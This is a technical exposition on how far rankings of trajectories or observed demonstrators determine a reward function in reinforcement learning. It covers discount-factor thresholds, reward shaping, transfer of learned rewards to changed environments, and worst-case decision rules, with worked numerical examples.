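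The return still needed always stays within the range the agent can achieve. After a step worth 1, it is at most (1/(1 − γ) − 1)/γ, which equals 1/(1 − γ). After a step worth 0, it is below 1/γ, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) because γ is at least 0.5. The return still needed after T steps is discounted by $\gamma^T$, so its contribution to the total tends to zero.

If the sequence constructed in this way is $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, the tie gives

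$$x=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t b_t.$$

Any other reward for the middle loop would break it. For x = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the sequence consists of the binary digits of 0.3 after the point, which are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with the last four repeating forever.

### The exact threshold

This construction is a case of writing numbers in a base that need not be whole. Komornik, Lai and Pedicini (2009), in *Generalized Golden Ratios of Ternary Alphabets*, recall a general condition for it. With a finite set of digits and base 1/γ, the discounted sums fill the whole interval between their lowest and highest values exactly when

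$$\text{largest gap between digits}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{highest digit}-\text{lowest digit}).$$

For the digits 0 and 1, this requires γ ≥ 1/2. The outsider can manage with a smaller γ by comparing two trajectories that both vary. One trajectory begins with the middle loop and the other with the loop worth 0, and afterwards both use only the loops worth 0 and 1. At each later step their rewards differ by −1, 0 or 1. These three digits have gaps of 1 and a range of 2, so their discounted sums fill the interval from −γ/(1 − γ) to γ/(1 − γ) when γ is at least 1/3.

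That interval then extends to at least 1/2, so if x is at most 1/2, some pair of trajectories of this form ties, and the tie determines x. If x is larger, the same argument with the loop worth 1 in place of the loop worth 0 determines 1 − x. For example, at γ = 1/3 and x = 2/9, the reward sequence x, 0, 1, 0, 0, … ties with 0, 1, 0, 0, …, because 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.

Below 1/3, the dictionary order always leaves a range of values for x.

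| γ | Values of x that give the same ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1/3 or more | a single value |

These calculations also bear on a general theorem from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) about whether transforming an agent's reward can make it cautious about risk. Economists model caution by applying a concave function to a person's utility, so that a second million is worth less than the first. For an agent that adds up rewards, the equivalent would be a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return.

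Their Theorem 2 rules this out for γ ≥ 0.5. If two rewards rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. By the lemma on constant differences in returns, the rewards then differ only by shaping and scale. So no new reward can reproduce a standard curved utility function (exponential, isoelastic or quadratic) of the original returns, unless those returns are all equal.

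The proof represents each sequence as a point whose coordinates are the discounted counts of its state-action pairs. Repeating one pair forever gives a corner of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to more dimensions. When γ ≥ 0.5, the sequences that use only two pairs fill the whole edge between their corners. Ties in the ranking between points on these edges determine the direction in which the return increases.

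The theorem needs only γ ≥ 1/3. Skalse and Abate did not know whether it needed γ ≥ 0.5. Because the theorem allows every sequence of state-action pairs, the pairs behave like self-loops at a single state. We can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and the argument for the middle loop then fixes each of the other rewards separately. If there are at least three pairs, the threshold cannot be lower, because the three-loop graph is then a counterexample.

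A lemma in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) also recovers the sizes of rewards from a ranking alone. If a person judges a partial trajectory by its summed reward plus the value of the state where it stops, their preferences determine the reward up to a positive factor and an added constant. The proof compares one-step trajectories from every state-action pair into one fixed state, so it applies to a deterministic process only if every arc leads to that state.

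### When the graph rules out most sequences

Restricting the ranking to possible trajectories changes the answer considerably. Skalse and Abate point out that if the process is a tree whose end states give no reward, the returns under a second reward can be any increasing transformation of the original returns. Each complete path ends with an arc that no other complete path uses, so changing the reward on that arc changes only that path's total. The texts that a language model can produce from a prompt form such a tree, so a noiseless ranking of completed texts gives the order of their totals but no information about the gaps between them.

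A graph can also be strongly connected and aperiodic, with a discount factor near 1, and still leave x undetermined. Suppose that the agent chooses among three loops at a central state, and that two of the loops take 20 steps and one takes 21. The agent has no other choices. Let the rewards on the first steps of the loops be 0, x and 1, and all other rewards 0. At γ = 0.9, everything that happens after the first loop has a weight of at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The total that later loops can contribute is at most

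$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{1-0.9^{20}}\approx 0.14.$$

The first difference between two trajectories therefore decides their order for every x between 0.14 and 0.86. This depends on the total discounting between one choice and the next. Skalse and Abate consider γ ≥ 0.5 a mild assumption because practitioners typically set γ to 0.9 or more, but on a graph with long stretches between choices, a high γ per step is not enough.

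### Bounds for an arbitrary graph

Skalse and colleagues give general bounds on what a noiseless ranking can determine about the reward, starting with rankings of finite trajectories that may have any length and start in any state. They prove in Theorem 3.10 that such a ranking never determines the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible transitions. On the possible transitions, any change to the reward that leaves the ranking the same must be a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps the same ones equal to zero.

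The second part follows from comparing one-step trajectories with each other, which gives the order of the rewards, and with a zero-step trajectory, which gives their signs.

A ranking of trajectories can fix the reward up to scale, or it can leave the reward free up to any zero-preserving monotonic transformation. In one of the paper's examples, a single state has two self-loops with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second loop once gives the same return as taking the first loop twice, so the ranking fixes the ratio of the rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. The paper's example of the opposite extreme has only one nonzero reward, so a zero-preserving monotonic transformation only changes the scale. Two parallel arcs into a terminal state show the additional freedom better. If their rewards are 1 and 3, every trajectory returns 0, 1 or 3, and replacing the 3 with 100 doesn't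 change how any two trajectories compare.

For infinite discounted trajectories from the initial states, Theorem 3.11 gives only a lower bound on the set of reward changes that preserve the order. This set includes at least the changes that preserve preferences over lotteries, namely shaping with equal initial potentials, positive scaling and changes to unreachable arcs. The proof is that Boltzmann choice probabilities show which trajectory has the higher return, so a change that leaves those probabilities the same cannot affect the order. The theorem does not establish which other changes might also preserve it.

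In Remark C.12 of the same paper, Skalse and colleagues note that on some graphs, zero-preserving monotonic transformations other than scaling can also leave the order of infinite trajectories unchanged, but they do not determine exactly which ones. They were unsure whether there is any process in which every such transformation changes the order, or even one in which some do.

In the three-loop graph with γ ≥ 1/3, the ranking fixes x, so every such transformation except a change of scale changes the ranking. At γ = 0.2, only some do. Moving x from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the ranking, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 does not. Some transformations also change the ranking in the three-state example at γ = 1/2, where only the sign of the advantage of going to C matters. Changing the rewards from 1, 2, 4 and 0 to 10, 11, 12 and 0 reverses the ranking from A, because going to C is then worth 10/3 less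 than going to B.

The graph also shows a gap in the remark by Skalse and colleagues. They argue that the order of finite trajectories determines the order of infinite ones, because the outsider can compare longer and longer initial segments. This comparison works when one infinite trajectory is strictly better, but it can miss a tie that exists only in the limit.

At γ = 0.2 and x = 0.25, the middle loop followed by zeros returns 0.25. The loop worth 0 followed by the best loop forever also returns 0.25, so the two infinite trajectories tie. Every initial segment of the second trajectory returns less than 0.25, so it is worse than the corresponding segment of the first. At x = 0.3 the initial segments rank the same way, but the infinite trajectories no longer tie. The two values of x give the same ranking of all finite trajectories but different rankings of infinite ones.

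No exact characterisation for arbitrary graphs seems to have appeared since. Skalse and Abate left restricted sets of trajectories for further work. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterises how far policies determine a reward, rather than how far a noiseless ranking of trajectories does. No condition on the graph and the discount factor alone can cover every case, because how tightly the ranking constrains the reward can also depend on the true reward. In the three-loop graph at γ = 0.2, if the true middle reward is 0.3, the ranking is consistent with any value between 0.25 and 0.75. If it is 0.2, the ranking fixes it exactly, because using the middle loop once and then the zero-reward loop forever ties with using the zero-reward loop once, the best loop once, and then the zero-reward loop forever.

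## Using a learned reward on a changed graph

A reward that is correct up to shaping is safe to use on the graph the data came from, because shaping doesn't change the ranking of infinite discounted trajectories that start from the same state. But people often want to use the reward on a different graph. For example, an engineer may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it to train a physical robot, whose actions have slightly different effects. These differences delete, add or redirect arcs of the transition graph.

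Deleting arcs is usually harmless. Every trajectory on the smaller graph already existed on the larger one, so the learned reward ranks the remaining trajectories as it did before. But if a deletion leaves a state with no outgoing arcs, trajectories end there and their returns depend on that state's potential. Adding or redirecting arcs is riskier because it creates trajectories that the person never compared.

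### An added arc

Suppose states u and v each have a self-loop with reward 1, and a one-way arc from u to v has true reward −5. An outsider who learns the reward from long-run averages may well assign this arc +5, because crossing it once does not affect those averages. Someone then adds a return arc from v to u with reward 0.

| Behaviour | Average under true reward | Average under learned reward |
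|---|---|---|
| Stay at u or at v | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate between u and v | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The best behaviour is to stay put, but an agent trained on the learned reward would alternate and lose 3.5 per step compared with staying.

The outsider's error is a shaping with Φ(u) = 0 and Φ(v) = 10. It would be harmless if the new return arc's reward were shaped by the same potential, giving 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The loop would then sum to 5 − 10 = −5, as it does under the true reward. The error matters because the return arc has its true reward of 0 while the other arc has a shaped reward.

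A comparison on the new graph would give the right value for x, the learned reward for the return arc. Suppose the person reports that one trip round the new loop is worth 7 less than two laps at u. Then 5 + x − 2 = −7, so x = −10.

Comparing discounted returns doesn't prevent this mistake, even though those returns include the reward for crossing. At γ = 0.9, shaping with Φ(u) = 0 and Φ(v) = 100/9 again changes the reward for crossing from −5 to 5, and it lowers the reward for the self-loop at v from 1 to −1/9. From u, both rewards give a return of 10 for staying and 4 for crossing immediately. If we add an arc from v back to u with a reward of 0 in both cases, alternating forever returns about −26.3 under the true reward and +26.3 under the learned one.

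Fixed-horizon comparisons would rule out this error, since on this graph they leave only the per-step constant undetermined. But an error in that constant can still cause bad decisions when the graph changes. If the true reward is −1 per step and the learned reward is 3 higher, the agent sees a reward of 2 per step and would never take a new exit worth 0.

Parallel one-way arcs can cause an error that no potential can correct. Suppose two arcs lead from u to v with true rewards 10 and 0, and the outsider learns them as 0 and 10. Long-run averages cannot reveal the mistake, because the arcs run between components and so lie on no cycle. After someone adds a return arc with reward 0, the loops through the first and second arcs truly average 5 and 0, but the learned reward gives 0 and 5. Changing the return arc's reward cannot fix this, because both loops use that arc once and their averages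 shift equally.

### Redirected arcs

An action may also keep its name but lead somewhere new. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this breaks the equivalence between shaped rewards. If an action used to lead to t and now leads to t′, its learned reward still contains γΦ(t), whereas shaping on the new graph would require γΦ(t′). The reward is therefore wrong by

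$$\gamma\bigl(\Phi(t)-\Phi(t')\bigr).$$

In the three-state example without discounting, shaping with Φ(B) = −2 and zero elsewhere changes the rewards from 1, 2, 4 and 0 to −1, 4, 4 and −2. The cycle sums are still 3 and 6. If the arc out of C then leads to A instead of B, with its reward unchanged, the new loop A-C-A averages 2 under the true reward and beats A-B-A, which averages 1.5. Under the learned reward, A-C-A averages 1 and A-B-A still averages 1.5, so the agent would choose A-B-A, the worse loop.

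Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the state and action. Their Theorem 4.2 applies to any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target number for each state-action pair. There is always a reward that differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the first environment, but whose expected reward in the second equals the target for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities changed. Data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged therefore don't constrain those expected rewards.

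The proof solves two linear equations for each changed pair: one preserves the old expected reward and the other sets the new one. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so a solution always exists. For example, suppose an action leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4. Rewards of 50 for reaching x and −50 for reaching y average 0 before the change and 10 after it. Smaller changes in the probabilities require larger rewards to produce the same error, so limiting the size of rewards would weaken the result.

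In a deterministic graph, each action has only one possible outcome, so reward cannot be shifted between outcomes. The theorem's conclusion still holds because the reward for a previously impossible transition is unconstrained. If the outsider records rewards by state, action and next state, an action redirected to a different next state gets a reward that no comparison has tested.

Skalse and colleagues note that recording rewards by state and action alone removes this freedom, but in a deterministic process it still allows every shaping transformation. A single potential then determines the errors on all redirected arcs, so the possible errors span at most n dimensions, no matter how many arcs change.

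### Two agents with the same reward

An outsider can remove some of the shaping freedom by watching agents with the same reward in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues begin with one maximum-entropy demonstrator who acts forever, with γ below 1 and a known weight λ on the randomness bonus. Their Theorem 1 takes any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of states. It states that exactly one reward makes this policy optimal with v as its value function. If the demonstrator takes an arc a from s to s′ with probability π(a), that reward is

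$$r(a)=\lambda\log\pi(a)+v(s)-\gamma v(s').$$

The function v is arbitrary, so a single policy leaves n dimensions of freedom, which are the shapings with potential −v.

To confirm that v is the value function for this reward, let g be the actual value function minus v, divided by λ. The demonstrator's value equation makes $e^{g(s)}$ a weighted average of $e^{\gamma g(s')}$ over the possible next arcs. Where g is largest, this implies max g ≤ γ max g, so g is never positive. The same argument where g is smallest shows that g is never negative.

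Theorem 2 adds a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transitions. For each state and action, let s₁′ and s₂′ be the next states in the two environments. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1 w_1(s_1')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2 w_2(s_2')$$

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. (With random transitions, averages over next states replace w₁(s₁′) and w₂(s₂′).) For such a pair, either no reward fits both policies or the policies determine the reward up to the per-step constant. The reason is that any undetected change must have the form of the left side in the first environment and the right side in the second. If one of the functions is constant, so is the change.

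### Two discount factors on one graph

For two agents on the same deterministic graph, whether the reward is determined depends only on which states share predecessors. Let D be a change that neither agent's behaviour reveals. It must be shaping under both discount factors, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂, so on every arc from s to s′

$$\gamma_1\Phi_1(s')-\Phi_1(s)=\gamma_2\Phi_2(s')-\Phi_2(s).$$

Moving the terms for s′ to one side gives

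$$\gamma_1\Phi_1(s')-\gamma_2\Phi_2(s')=\Phi_1(s)-\Phi_2(s).$$

The right side depends only on the state the agent leaves, so if s has arcs to both x and y, the left side must have the same value at x and y. Two states are linked if they have a common predecessor, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Fu and colleagues introduced this condition, and Cao and colleagues made it precise.

If all states are linked, the left side equals one constant c everywhere. Every state has an outgoing arc, so the right side also equals c everywhere. Solving the two equations gives

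$$\Phi_1=\frac{c(1-\gamma_2)}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}$$

at every state. The potential is constant, so only the per-step constant remains undetermined. Kang uses the same separation step to study rewards that depend only on the state.

The discount factors should be far apart because the formula divides by γ₁ − γ₂, which magnifies errors in the observed policies when the difference is small. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the division multiplies those errors by 100.

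If the states fall into several linked groups, each group can have its own constant. Let c(x) be the constant for the group containing x, and c⁺(x) the constant for the group containing the successors of x. The potential

$$\Phi_1(x)=\frac{c(x)-\gamma_2c^+(x)}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}$$

then gives an undetected change for any choice of constants, so the remaining freedom has one dimension per group. This agrees with an exact test from Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test subtracts the transition matrix of each action from that of the first action, stacks the results, and checks whether the rank is n − 1. In a deterministic graph, the rank is n minus the number of linked groups.

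### Where linking fails

The three-state example is strongly connected and aperiodic, but its states are not all linked. B and C share the predecessor A, while A's only predecessor is B, and B leads only to A. This gives two groups, {A} and {B, C}, so two discount factors leave two dimensions undetermined.

One of those dimensions can be dangerous. For agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, every infinite trajectory from A returns 40 more under the rewards 57, −50, 44 and 16 than under the true rewards 1, 2, 4 and 0. We therefore cannot tell the two rewards apart from these agents' behaviour, although a more patient agent would behave differently under each.

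| Discount factor | Short loop forever, true | Long loop forever, true | Short loop forever, learned | Long loop forever, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 201 | 377 | 365 |

A third agent would settle the matter. If a change (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) to the four rewards is undetected at γ, then comparing the two loops gives

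$$(d_1-d_3)+\gamma(d_1+d_2-d_3-d_4)+\gamma^2(d_1-d_4)=0.$$

If a quadratic in γ is zero at three different values of γ, all its coefficients are zero, so all four changes must be equal. Three discount factors therefore leave only the per-step constant undetermined.

Two agents are not enough in this example because each agent's behaviour fixes at most m − n numbers, which is one here, and determining the reward up to the per-step constant takes m − 1, which is three. In general, two agents can suffice only if m is at least 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues show that two agents in environments with the same states and actions suffice if and only if a matrix with two columns per state has rank 2n − 1. Random environments with 18 states and 5 actions met this condition in all 100 of their trials.

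On a periodic graph, using more discount factors may never remove the remaining ambiguity in the reward. The agent visits the classes of states in a fixed cycle, so adding a separate constant to the arcs out of each class changes every return from a given start state by the same amount, for any γ. If the graph is strongly connected with period p, at least p dimensions of ambiguity remain.

The grid experiment by Rolland and colleagues avoids this problem because an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is, which links the two chessboard colours. The moves also include random noise, but it is the same for every action and cancels when the test subtracts transition matrices. Two agents with different discount factors were enough to recover the reward up to a constant on this 100-square grid.

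Rolland and colleagues prove that some freedom in the reward remains, however many agents are observed, if part of the state evolves independently of the agents' actions, as the weather or a stock market might. In a deterministic process, a calendar is such a variable. All agents receive a bonus on every Monday step equally, so it never affects a choice. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless in a new environment if the agent still cannot influence the calendar.

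### Assumptions about the form of the reward

One demonstrator can be enough if the reward depends only on the state the agent leaves. An undetected shaping must then add the same amount to every arc out of a state, so its potential is equal at all successors of that state. If all states are linked, the potential is constant. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is also necessary for this result in a deterministic process.

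A state-only reward also transfers well because a new or redirected arc automatically gets the reward of the state it leaves. Fu and colleagues tested this with a method that learns a state-only reward and a separate shaping term. In one task, the agent learned to pass a wall on the left, but then the wall moved and the agent had to pass on the right. The agent consistently reached the goal only when it used the state-only reward from this method. Other learned rewards still favored the old route, which the wall now blocked.

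In a second task, the researchers disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, while a reused policy copied from the demonstrations scored −59. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the transfer was far from perfect.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may be wrong. In the example with u and v, staying at u is worth 1 and crossing is worth −5, and no state-only reward can represent that difference. Kang also notes that deterministic systems with little branching often fail the linking condition.

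Economists usually assume instead that the reward of one action in each state is already known, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption. In a standard model of bus maintenance, the known action is replacing the engine. When γ is below 1, any nonzero potential changes at least one of the known rewards, so knowing them rules out shaping. This method needs no linking, but an error in a supposedly known reward will distort the others.

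### Acting when several rewards fit

An outsider doesn't always need to determine the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits two observed agents also gives the best policy for a third environment, again with a randomness bonus. By their Theorem 11, this happens exactly when watching an optimal agent in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward.

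They demonstrate this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of that choice. The rank for two environments was 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks.

When the candidate rewards disagree about what to do, the outsider can choose the decision whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where they criticise the usual practice of picking any reward that fits and treating it as true. For planning in a changed environment, the loss is the difference between the best possible return and the return of the chosen policy. The outsider can also use the size of the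 worst loss to judge whether the available data are good enough for the task.

The algorithm they analyse solves a narrower problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the data and reports the midpoint. In a small driving example with six pieces of feedback, the possible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the midpoint was 0.20. The true value was 0.39. The midpoint could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fits the data could give an error of 1.64.

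The same rule applies to the new loop between u and v. Suppose the outsider knows only that the crossing is worth between −5 and 5. Staying put could forgo up to 1.5 per step, and always alternating could lose up to 3.5 per step. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, at 1.05 per step, by spending 30% of its steps on the new loop and the rest on a self-loop.

This answer depends on the assumed range. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1, but shaping alone sets no limit. If the crossing could be worth any amount, every policy would have an infinite worst-case loss. Following the rule can also be risky. If the crossing is actually worth −5, the recommended mixture averages −0.05 per step, whereas staying put guarantees 1.

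Here it would be better to ask the person whether they prefer one trip round the new loop to two laps at u. The answer shows whether the crossing is worth more than 2, which is all the agent needs to choose between alternating and staying.
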